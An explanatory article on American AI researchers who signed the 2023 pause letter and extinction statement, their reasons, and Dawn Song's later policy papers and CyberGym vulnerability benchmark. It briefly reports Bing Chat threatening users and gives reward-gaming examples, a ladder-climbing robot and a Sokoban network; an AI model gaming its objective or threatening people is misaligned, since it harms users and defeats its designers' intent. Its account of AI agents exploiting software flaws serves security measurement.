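# American university AI lab heads who signed the 2023 AI risk letters

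## The two letters of 2023 and the lab heads who signed them

In the spring of 2023, two public documents brought the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity from specialist circles into the news. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published the first, the pause letter, on March 22. It called for AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the danger of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

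Company chiefs and celebrities got most of the attention, but the signers also included American professors who run AI research groups or are senior figures in the field, among them Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, Bart Selman of Cornell and Gary Marcus of New York University. They did not all sign the same letter, and the two letters commit a signer to very different things.

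### What the signers put their names to

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of about two pages, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the company OpenAI's newest large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and work with language. "Labs" here means companies, and only a few of them could build anything bigger. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

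The signers wanted labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signers also asked policymakers for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to separate real material from synthetic, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

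Some of this was vague; for instance, there was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute suggested in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a limit could apply to the total computation used in a training run, which it called a good proxy for a system's power. It also conceded that the wider governance program would take longer than six months.

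The reasons in the letter range from propaganda and job losses to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and the loss of control over civilization. Someone who worried only about misinformation could find a reason to sign, as could someone who worried about extinction, but both had to accept or at least tolerate the pause.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* consists of a single claim, that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. It proposes no law, regulator or other remedy for signatories to accept, sets no deadline, and is addressed to nobody in particular.

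### Why one sentence could hold so many people

The center deliberately kept the statement brief. Its stated aim was to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to see how many others shared it. In its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the center later contrasted the statement, which tried to establish a consensus about risk, with the pause letter, which called for a specific policy on a fixed timetable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the extinction statement but had refused to sign the pause letter, draws the same distinction in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

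A signer of the single-sentence statement could put the chance of extinction at one percent or at fifty, and expect the danger in five years or in a century. Signers could also disagree completely about what to do, and the list of names is the clearest evidence of this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signers. The pause letter was meant to stop their companies' next training runs, yet they could agree that the risk deserved priority and continue building.

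Because the extinction statement is so broad, a signature on it shows only that a person thought the risk real enough to rank with nuclear war, not how they thought the harm would come about. Critics noticed this quickly. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, objected that the statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction. Anyone can describe how a pandemic or a nuclear war kills people, but readers of the statement have to supply the mechanism for AI themselves.

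Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told critics that societies can manage several risks at once. In the press release, he had similarly urged governments and the industry to confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with malicious use and misinformation. This is a fair answer to people who feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. It doesn't really answer Cristianini's objection, because someone can accept that governments can handle both problems and still want to know what the extinction threat consists of.

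The pause letter had drawn a similar complaint. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Shani Murray, who was writing for the university, that he shared his colleagues' concerns but had not signed the letter. He thought it paid too little attention to "concrete, real dangers and actionable plans".

Signing the pause letter did not mean agreeing with all of it. The Future of Life Institute said that its staff had written the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and that the other signatories learned of the letter only when someone asked them to sign. Selman and Marcus therefore signed a text that other people had written. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an interview study of early signers by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports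 that Moshe Vardi of Rice University signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Others signed without expecting a pause, mainly to get the public and regulators to pay attention.

### A third text, in 2025

The Future of Life Institute returned to the subject on October 22, 2025, when it released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement is almost as short as the extinction statement, but it demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

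Mowshowitz places the later statement between the two earlier documents. It does more than name a priority, but it would not restrict ordinary AI development unless someone was close to building a superintelligence. It is a useful test of how the 2023 signers' views developed, since a person who signed the extinction statement because it proposed no action would have to think again before signing this one.

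### Song, Selman and Marcus

Dawn Song is the clearest case of a lab head. She was a professor of computer science at Berkeley when she signed in 2023 and still is, and she co-directs the university's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence. She is known for her security research. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called her the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy and listed her near the top, directly after the heads of the three AI companies.

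Bart Selman signed as a professor of computer science at Cornell and a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He was still at Cornell in May 2024, when he prepared *The State of AI*, a set of slides for a panel of the National Science Board. According to the slides, he co-chaired a national roadmap for AI research in 2019 with Yolanda Gil, another former AAAI president.

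Selman had connections to the people who organized the letters. He has ties to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads at Berkeley, and Russell was one of the experts whom the Future of Life Institute consulted on the pause letter. The institute also hosts a profile, *Bart Selman*, in which he writes about guarding against existential risks (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). These connections mean that his and Russell's signatures are not two fully independent judgments, though they don't make his less sincere.

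Gary Marcus is a lab head only in a loose sense. He signed the pause letter as an AI researcher and professor emeritus at New York University, a title he still holds. As a retired professor, he had no university lab to run, and his influence in 2023 came from his writing and public argument about AI. He is included here because of his standing and because he backed a pause while doubting the talk of extinction.

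### Who signed what

The comparison also includes six other American academics. In the table, "unknown" means that the lists and reports discussed below neither confirm nor rule out a signature.

| Name | Post | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn Song | Professor, UC Berkeley; co-director of the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
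| Bart Selman | Professor, Cornell; past president of AAAI | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Gary Marcus | Professor emeritus, New York University | Yes | Unknown; not on the long list | Unknown |
| Scott Niekum | Associate professor, University of Massachusetts Amherst; head of the SCALAR lab | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Andrew Barto | Professor emeritus, University of Massachusetts Amherst | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
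| Michael Wellman | Professor and chair of computer science and engineering, University of Michigan | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Pierre Baldi | Distinguished professor of computer science, UC Irvine | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Peter Stone | Associate chair of computer science and director of robotics, University of Texas at Austin | Yes, by a press report | Unknown; not on the long list | Unknown |
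| Moshe Vardi | University Professor, Rice University | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Niekum's laboratory works on safe and aligned learning for robots, and NPR (2023) interviewed him about the extinction statement the day after its release. Barto co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. He later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Richard Sutton. Heise reported in *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* that the two men used the occasion to criticize companies for releasing products without enough testing.

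The extinction column is the most reliable because the Center for AI Safety verified each signatory by email or personal contact. Its newer page shows only about fifty of the best-known names, including Song and Barto, and would leave most of the table blank on its own. An older version lists several hundred people, including Selman, Niekum, Wellman, Baldi and Vardi, but not Marcus or Stone. Even that version is incomplete, so their absence doesn't prove that they declined to sign, though Marcus's absence fits what he has published on the subject.

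The evidence for the pause letter is more mixed. Selman, Marcus, Niekum, Barto and Vardi all appear in a selection of prominent signers that the Future of Life Institute attached to a PDF of the letter on May 5, 2023. Song and Wellman do not, but the selection includes only around a hundred of more than 27,000 names, so their absence doesn't mean they didn't sign. Baldi is also missing, although he signed on the first day, as he told Murray.

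The evidence for Stone's signature is the weakest of any "yes" in the table, though there is no particular reason to doubt the signature. It comes from the Dallas Innovates article *Elon Musk, Other Tech Leaders Call for 6-Month Pause*, published when the letter had a little over 1,000 signatures. The list was less reliable then. The text had leaked onto social media before its planned release, and the Future of Life Institute admitted that people had maliciously added false signatories. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top.

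The last column is empty because there is little evidence about which of the nine signed. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), highlights Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the scientists. None of the nine appears there or among the people the institute highlighted in its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement had 134,015 signatures by a later count on the Future of Life Institute's website, so a short list of celebrities and Nobel laureates is almost no evidence of whether a given computer scientist signed.

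Counts of the pause letter's signatures differ. Its page now shows 31,810, but Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 in under two months. Later removals alone cannot explain the gap, because the Future of Life Institute's PDF from that same spring gives 27,565. The larger figure most likely counted everyone who filled in the form, and the smaller ones only the names that had passed the institute's checks. This is an inference from the trouble with false signatures, since neither the institute's documents nor the interview study explains the difference.

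## Reasons given in interviews by Bart Selman and other lab heads

Bart Selman had talked publicly about the dangers of AI for years before he signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, but no published explanation of either signature has been found. His reasons can only be inferred from older interviews, which show what he believed before GPT-4 existed. Several other signers explained their reasons within weeks, either to reporters or to Struckman and Kupiec, two students who interviewed early signers for a study.

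### Selman before the letters

In 2008, Selman and Eric Horvitz chaired a AAAI panel on the risks of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he recalled that the thirty or forty researchers on the panel generally thought it was too early to worry. AI was still a very academic subject, and he thought they had been right at the time. He said this changed as AI systems started to work and people such as Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark pressed the issue.

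By 2015 Selman was working with the Future of Life Institute. Ju (2015) reported in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* that Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes helped write an earlier open letter for the institute, which urged people to explore AI's opportunities and risks. They also won a grant, from money Elon Musk had pledged, to predict whether superintelligence was possible and when it might arrive. Even then, Selman said the economy was the nearer problem and that technology was arguably destroying more jobs than it created.

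In 2017, Selman signed the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines for AI research that came out of a conference that year. He said in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he had always seen AI as an academic discipline without direct effects on society, but that this was changing fast, so researchers and companies needed rules. He also thought researchers had a particular duty to speak up, because the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows what is in it.

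He argued that even a small probability of catastrophe deserved serious attention because the harm would be so large, even if the dangerous systems were far off or never came. Researchers disagreed about the size of the risk, but he was "quite certain it's not zero". He added that only part of the research community needed to work on it. His reasoning partly supports the extinction statement, but the statement asks for much more, since it calls for making the risk a global priority alongside nuclear war.

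The 2017 interview offers much less support for a pause. Selman said of advanced AI in general that "It's not something we should stop", and that people should embrace it in a well-thought-out way. This doesn't contradict the pause letter, which didn't call for stopping most AI research, but nothing he told Conn supports a halt in training. Some of his worries were about systems that were too stupid, such as a self-driving car that has no concept of driving and may not detect the person in front of it.

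In his profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, he gives a simpler reason for spending research money on existential risks: "we cannot fully understand the future path of AI". The profile is undated, but its photograph was uploaded in September 2021, so he probably wrote the text before the letters.

The May 2021 podcast interview is the fullest source. Selman guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, was 20 or 25 years away. He wasn't confident about the date and said he had learned never to claim that deep learning couldn't do something. He thought AGI and superintelligence would almost inevitably come if humanity survived.

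Selman's best illustration of the danger came from his own research on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. Older planning programs could handle about a hundred pushes. His group trained a neural network with reinforcement learning, and it solved puzzles that took 1,500 to 2,000 steps. A human player discovers within a minute that a box pushed into any corner is stuck, but the network learned to avoid a corner only if that corner had appeared in training. It would push a box into any other. Selman's students didn't believe this until they ran the experiment.

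The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked Selman to imagine that pushing a box into a corner was morally abhorrent. Selman agreed that this would make the puzzle an example of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue their goals in ways that fit human values. A system can pass the final test and still be missing something so obvious to its designers that they never thought to check for it.

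When Perry asked whether existential risk from AI was a legitimate threat, Selman said it was, but that the timescale was unclear. He expected more practical threats, such as AI systems that break into computer networks, to come sooner and take up most of people's attention. He ranked growing income inequality as the highest short-term risk.

Some of what Selman said in 2021 is close to the pause letter. He feared that AI would become so useful and profitable that companies would give alignment too little attention, much as social networks had become too profitable to fix easily. He thought regulation might be necessary where safety reduced profits. But he wanted to address the race between countries by sharing research rather than slowing it down. Perry objected that sharing would bring AGI sooner and make it available to people who might misuse it. Selman accepted this but still preferred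 openness because more researchers could then examine each system.

At the end of the interview, he also worried that people might become so overwhelmed by the risks that they would decide not to develop useful AI. On this evidence, it is easier to understand why he signed the extinction statement than why he signed the pause letter. If something changed his mind about slowing down between 2021 and 2023, he is not known to have explained it. He may have said more in a two-part interview about ChatGPT and society on the podcast AI and You.

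### A third letter, and what Selman has said since

In April 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, AAAI published a letter signed by its president, its president-elect and seventeen past presidents, including Selman. They offered what they called "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field".

The AAAI leaders wanted governments to give scientists enough resources to research large-scale models, encourage good risk assessment practices, and regulate AI applications. They wanted companies to give university researchers access to corporate models and share information about their safety work. The dangers they listed were errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors, and effects on jobs, and they did not mention extinction or a pause.

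The pause letter asked AI companies to stop training bigger models, while the AAAI leaders' April letter asked them to let more people work with their existing models. Although nearly opposite, these requests are compatible. Outside researchers would have had more time to study GPT-4 if nobody had been training its successor, and the pause letter also called for public funding for safety research. Still, Selman's signature on the April letter gave no indication that he had just endorsed a moratorium.

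Selman's later public statements are much closer to the AAAI letter. In slides for the National Science Board in May 2024, he argued that universities needed shared national computing and data resources, partly so they could develop "robust, reliable, fair, and safe AI". He also wanted AI research programs to emphasize ethics, interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a system) and compatibility with humans. The National Science Board's *Approved Minutes, Plenary Open Session, 488th Meeting* (2024), which mistakenly place him at Northwestern University, record that he proposed a public-private partnership to supply the resources. Asked whether people can adapt as fast as AI develops, he and Kenneth Forbus answered that AI should "augment, not replace" them.

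The panel was supposed to cover risks as well as benefits, so Selman had a chance to raise extinction or a pause. His slides mention neither, but the minutes summarize most answers in one line and may leave out something he said about them.

Selman's most recent known statement comes from a panel that Griffin (2025) wrote up in *AI's Path Forward* for the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research. Selman said the subfields of AI were growing back together after years apart, and predicted a lot of work on speeding up scientific discovery. The panelists also discussed safety and governance, especially since AI systems might help to build their successors, and described AGI as a spectrum of abilities more than a single event. Griffin does not attribute those remarks to any one panelist, so they can't be counted as Selman's own. Selman has neither repeated nor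 withdrawn his support for a pause in any of these places.

### What the early signers told two students

Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signer connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a message from a student was more likely to get through. They got 37 contributions from 143 emails. They spoke with 21 signers, and the other contributors answered one of two online forms.

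Respondents to the forms rated statements from one to five. Some were about whether the letter reflected their own thoughts, whether its signers were largely unified, and whether a moratorium was necessary and would happen. Others were about whether AGI was likely within a lifetime, whether AI would do more good than harm, and whether accidental misalignment was a greater concern than deliberate misuse. Struckman and Kupiec chart the ratings in an appendix but base their account on the conversations and written comments, which seems sensible given how few people answered.

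Almost none of the signers had seriously hoped for a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Some signed to give developers an excuse to be careful, since a company that slows down alone risks falling behind competitors. Others wanted to prompt regulators to act or to influence the public. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University was an extreme case among those addressing the public. He thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, but signed because its famous signatories could give it an impact.

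The study is a student course paper with, in its own words, an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". The students sought out signers and deliberately overrepresented MIT, so the study can't show how signers differed from colleagues who refused. All interviewees read and approved the way the paper represented them, which makes misquotation unlikely but also gave them a chance to tidy up their reasons. The paper is good evidence of what particular people said, but poor evidence of how common each reason was among the thousands of signers.

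Hindsight is also a problem because most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already fairly clear that no company would stop. By then, it was easy for interviewees to say they had never expected a pause.

Two other signers said much the same thing earlier, which makes hindsight a less likely explanation. In Alabama Public Radio's *An open letter signed by tech leaders, researchers proposes delaying AI development*, an interview from when the letter had just over a thousand signatures, Peter Stone said that the companies had no incentive to comply beyond their own moral compass. He said the letter probably wouldn't have the effect it directly called for, but he expected it to raise public awareness. Pierre Baldi told Murray (2023), before the middle of April, that he doubted a real worldwide pause was possible, but that the letter was useful for raising awareness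 anyway.

Stone thought a pause would be worthwhile because it would give academics time to teach the public what the models can't do, and governments time to work out rules. He compared the pace of development to going straight from the Model T to a national highway system with cars doing 80 miles an hour, with no time to think about regulations. Baldi had longer-term concerns. He thought GPT-4 was rapidly approaching general human ability, and wondered what would happen when many such systems could cooperate or compete, or when AGI could design political and economic systems.

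### Vardi, Barto, Kuipers and Isola

The American academics in the study had different worries. Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line of the letter, but valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He told Struckman and Kupiec that "Doomsday is not upon us" and worried instead about present problems: better phishing emails, a public that no longer sees the same reality, and automation that was starting to reach white-collar work.

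About a month later, Vardi signed the extinction statement. His reason for signing is unknown, but he may not have changed his mind, since a person can sign it while thinking extinction possible but not imminent. He had also told the students that he was not saying whether doomsday was coming, and he was one of the interviewees who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

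Andrew Barto complained that AI companies were letting the public try out untested products, which he said a civil engineer would not do with a new way of building bridges. Unexpected behavior had excited him in his early work on reinforcement learning, because the systems stayed in the laboratory, but it was less exciting in a product available to the whole world. He wanted strong regulation of industry that would leave research free, and admitted that this was hard to arrange. He repeated the complaint about untested products when he won the Turing Award.

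Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, also signed the pause letter. He thought the companies were in a contest that each feared might have only one winner. In his view, they did not want to destroy the world, but a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop. He also thought that people depend on trusting one another and the products they use, and that undermining this trust could do society huge damage.

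Phillip Isola of MIT, who had spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher, also blamed competition. He was most worried about weapons. He thought it nearly certain that many countries would adapt the new models for war, and he expected an arms race because the country with the best AI would have an advantage. Isola had supported open-source software all his life, but now found it "deeply uncomfortable" to think about whether companies should release such models openly. He would have preferred development to happen only in research, though he conceded that research and industry are hard to separate. He is also listed as a signatory of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement.

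Kuipers's argument about trust shows a weakness in the pause letter. If companies keep racing because they can't trust each other to stop, a public appeal does little to help, since it gives them no way to check on each other. The letter also called for a government moratorium if the companies didn't pause, so signers who hoped to influence regulators had a more plausible route to a slowdown than those who hoped to persuade the companies.

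Struckman and Kupiec sought out signers, so the best comparison with someone who refused to sign comes from UC Irvine. Padhraic Smyth, who signed, told Murray that researchers can write down the mathematics that lets a model learn but lack the tools to work out what it can do afterwards. He wanted audits and certification before release, as with cars and drugs. Sameer Singh, who did not sign, also thought that people were adopting the models faster than researchers could understand them, and feared that systems would seem just intelligent enough for critical jobs without being reliable. The two men held nearly the same view of the technology but disagreed about whether this letter was a good way to act on it.

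### The extinction statement and the pause letter compared

Scott Niekum is the only one of these academics with a known interview about the extinction statement itself, in NPR's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*. Asked whether unregulated AI would end civilization, he described a robot that gets a reward for every inch it rises off the ground. Its owner wants it to jump, but it fetches a ladder and climbs. This earns the reward, and the robot may have scratched something along the way. Niekum then asked listeners to imagine self-driving cars or AI weapons in place of the robot and ladder.

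This begins to answer the complaint that the statement never explains how AI would cause extinction. It explains how a system could cause harm that nobody intended. An argument for extinction also needs to explain why people couldn't switch the system off and how the damage would spread to everyone, and this explains neither.

Niekum told NPR that AI's existing harms were on the same spectrum as catastrophic ones such as extinction. He gave the example of facial recognition, which works less well on Black people and had already led to false arrests. He expected both the kinds and the levels of risk to grow as systems became more capable. He also said that work on safety and regulation had fallen far behind work on capabilities, and that "we need time to catch up and resources to do so".

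Almost anyone who defended the pause letter, which Niekum had also signed, could have made that last point. The three men also share the technical worry. Barto told the students that a system will optimize the objective it is given, and that its designers can't know beforehand what the result will look like. Selman's Sokoban network is a real example of a system that met its objective without learning what any human player knows. All three have worked on reinforcement learning, where a wrongly specified reward is a common problem, so it is natural that they chose similar examples.

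The interviews differ more in how comfortable the signers were with the text they signed. Many who explained signing the pause letter had to distance themselves from its main request, and defended signing it by pointing to the attention it would bring. Niekum didn't have to do this, because the extinction statement made no request that could fail. One interview is not enough to show that other signers of the statement felt the same way.

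## Dawn Song's policy papers and security research since signing

Much of Dawn Song's work since signing the extinction statement has been about what to do about the risk, which the statement left open. In her short October talk, *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future* (Song, 2024), she mentioned the statement in a single sentence. She said that "many of us" had signed it and that people need to reduce AI's risks, but "while fostering innovation". She did not explain how AI might cause extinction or say how likely she thought it was.

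Most of the talk was about policy. Song counted about 120 AI bills in Congress and about 600 in the states. She worried that ad hoc regulation would bring poor solutions and divide AI researchers. Even worse, it could mean a "lost opportunity to avert disastrous outcomes". Her caution about new laws therefore came from concern about catastrophe as well as a wish to protect innovation.

Earlier that year, she had co-written the *Science* article *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and 21 others. David Krueger, one of the 21, would soon criticize her next policy paper.

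### Five priorities and a plan to agree in advance

In September 2024, Song published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* with Bommasani, Arora and 14 other academics. They argued that AI rules should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks, which they thought was still very limited. They wrote that if policymakers wanted to adopt "highly committal policy", the evidence "should meet a high evidentiary standard", but they did not define either phrase.

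They cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, as an example of what goes wrong without shared evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it soon afterwards. People had disagreed about which risks to put first, whether and when those risks would appear, and who should be responsible for them. Song also cited the bill in her talk as an example of the "heated debates" splitting the field. She didn't say whether she had wanted it to pass, either in the talk or in the paper she co-wrote.

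Bommasani and colleagues set five priorities:

- Researchers should study a broad range of risks, from discrimination and scams to biological weapons and "extreme risks", and governments should pay for more of this work. Researchers should measure the marginal risk, meaning the risk an AI system adds to what existing tools such as search engines already make possible.
- Developers should disclose more about advanced models, perhaps through a public registry. American and European rules at the time used the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover, and the group saw no solid evidence for the chosen thresholds.
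- Society needs early warnings, both from laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities and from reports of misuse after release.
- Researchers should look for new ways to build safe AI, and society should strengthen its defenses, for instance by making computer systems more secure.
- AI researchers with opposing views should work together and rebuild trust.

This asks fairly little of governments beyond funding research and taking an interest in transparency requirements. Song was firmer in the talk, where she said that voluntary disclosure by developers wasn't enough and that regulation should standardize it.

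The group also proposed a blueprint for what Song calls "conditional response". Researchers and policymakers would list conditions that might arise, such as a model gaining a specific capability or causing a demonstrated harm, and agree beforehand on possible responses to each. To do this, they would classify the risks, study the marginal risk of each, classify the available policies, and then match policies to conditions.

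People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears, so this approach suits the signers of the extinction statement. It is hard to specify the trigger for each response and to decide who judges whether a model has met it.

OpenAI has written a trigger of this kind into its own safety rules. It rates a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This threshold is much more specific than anything in the September 2024 paper, but OpenAI both sets it and evaluates its own models against it, so a government using the same approach would need a more independent evaluator.

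### The objection that evidence will come too late

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies control much of the information outsiders would need. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

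Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and that record had given engineers false confidence. A government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to neglect these risks. The problem is worst for extinction, because nobody could legislate after observing it.

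Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They argue that poor understanding of a risk can justify delaying a ban, but is a reason to move quickly on rules that require developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents, and they list 15 such measures. They would also accept the computation thresholds that Bommasani and colleagues found unsupported, because a badly set reporting threshold would only create some extra paperwork.

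The September 2024 paper is less vulnerable to this than its most quoted line suggests. Its high standard applies only to highly committal policy, and most of the disclosure and incident reporting that its authors favored would count as process regulation. But they never said which policies count as highly committal, so an opponent of even a modest reporting rule could quote them against it. Casper and colleagues worried about this, and pointed out that Newsom had used similar language about evidence and science in his veto. They also called the four steps "unworkably vague", and said that an existing database of AI risks had arguably completed the first one already.

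They also complained about conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 authors, though not Song, had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and the paper hadn't disclosed those ties. The five included a vice president at Meta and several company founders. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what they were.

### Two more papers in 2025

The two sides still worked together. Casper and colleagues thanked Song and Rishi Bommasani for discussions, and Casper helped coordinate the writing of the next document Song worked on, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It set out a technical research agenda after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Song was on the eight-person planning committee with Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark.

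The group left policy research out of the agenda, so it recommends little to governments except faster investment in safety research, which the group thought was needed to keep up with commercial development. The agenda does cover ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, as well as risk thresholds, which the group thought rival companies and countries might want to share for their own benefit. Shared thresholds would help with the conditional blueprint, since governments can't agree on how to respond to a condition if each measures it differently.

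Song returned to policy that July with an article in *Science*, written with 19 co-authors. Bommasani, the lead author, explained its purpose in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), saying in an interview that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

The July paper's 20 authors wanted governments to encourage outside testing of models before release, make major companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal action for good-faith testing. Several of these proposals resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list. The 20 authors also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. This time they disclosed their industry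 ties and did not repeat the call for a high evidentiary standard.

This answers most of the objection, but not all of it. Casper and colleagues wanted governments to require risk assessments, while the July paper discussed incentives for testing before release. The paper also didn't specify how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model. Ten months after the blueprint was proposed, the paper still left rules that tie evidence to responses to future work.

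### A method more than a retreat

The September 2024 paper can arguably be read as a retreat from the extinction statement. Bommasani and colleagues described strong regulation to mitigate extreme risks as one "extreme position" and no regulation as the other, and placed themselves between the two. Some signers of the 2023 statement would identify with the first position and dislike seeing it called extreme.

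The statement did not call for regulation, though, so Song had no policy to withdraw. She cited the statement with approval in the same talk where she presented the paper. The paper lists extreme risks among those to study, predicts much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and calls for warning systems that might prevent "devastating consequences". Song seems to have added a method for deciding how to act on a risk she had already said deserved priority.

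The method makes some risks harder to act on than others. Scams have many victims who can be counted, while the July 2025 article lists loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence. A signer who thinks extinction is urgent could reasonably find this too slow. Song's co-authored papers show what she was willing to endorse, but not how likely she thinks extinction is, so she may or may not share that worry.

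### Measuring what AI can do to software

Song's security research puts the first and third priorities into practice. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), a review she co-wrote, rated each stage of attack and defense on a four-level scale, from no demonstrated effect of AI to large-scale real-world use. Most AI attacks on software had appeared only in research, but criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people through phishing and deepfakes. Song and her colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

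Song gave the same forecast in a November 2025 talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025), and called cybersecurity one of the biggest areas of AI risk. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to fix them all, and fixes take time to reach users. She cited an estimate that hospitals take an average of 471 days to install fixes.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is her group's best-known benchmark. It uses 1,507 real flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 open-source projects. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps, gets the old code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the old version and not the repaired one, so a computer can mark the answer without human judgment.

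The best agent without extended reasoning, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9 percent of the flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 22.0 percent with extended reasoning. The agents also found 34 previously unknown flaws, which the group reported to the software's maintainers. Ten of them turned up by accident during the main test, and Wang and colleagues calculated that these ten had gone unnoticed for an average of 969 days.

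Scores then rose quickly. Song said in November 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, had scored about 28 percent with one attempt per flaw and about 67 percent with 30 attempts, counting a flaw as solved if any attempt succeeded. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8 percent, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

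These numbers come from different setups. Tech Jacks Solutions, a company that tracks the scores, warns that Anthropic tested an earlier Mythos model on all 1,507 flaws, while the original results came from a sample of 300. Setup differences could easily explain a two-point gap between the leading models, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 18 to 85 percent. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a paper from the company depthfirst, argues that errors in the test now obscure differences among the top scores.

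### A worked example of marginal risk

CyberGym's task also illustrates marginal risk. Suppose developers have published descriptions of 100 flaws, with no working demonstration of any. Skilled people could already produce the demonstrations without AI. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about five hours per flaw, so the baseline is about 500 hours of expert work.

An agent with an 18 percent success rate would save an attacker about 90 of those hours, and one with an 85.6 percent rate would save about 428. Each flaw is as harmful as before, but more people can now exploit it, sooner and at less expense. The hours saved matter a great deal if hospitals leave the flaws open for 471 days, but would add almost no risk at either score if every user had already installed the fixes.

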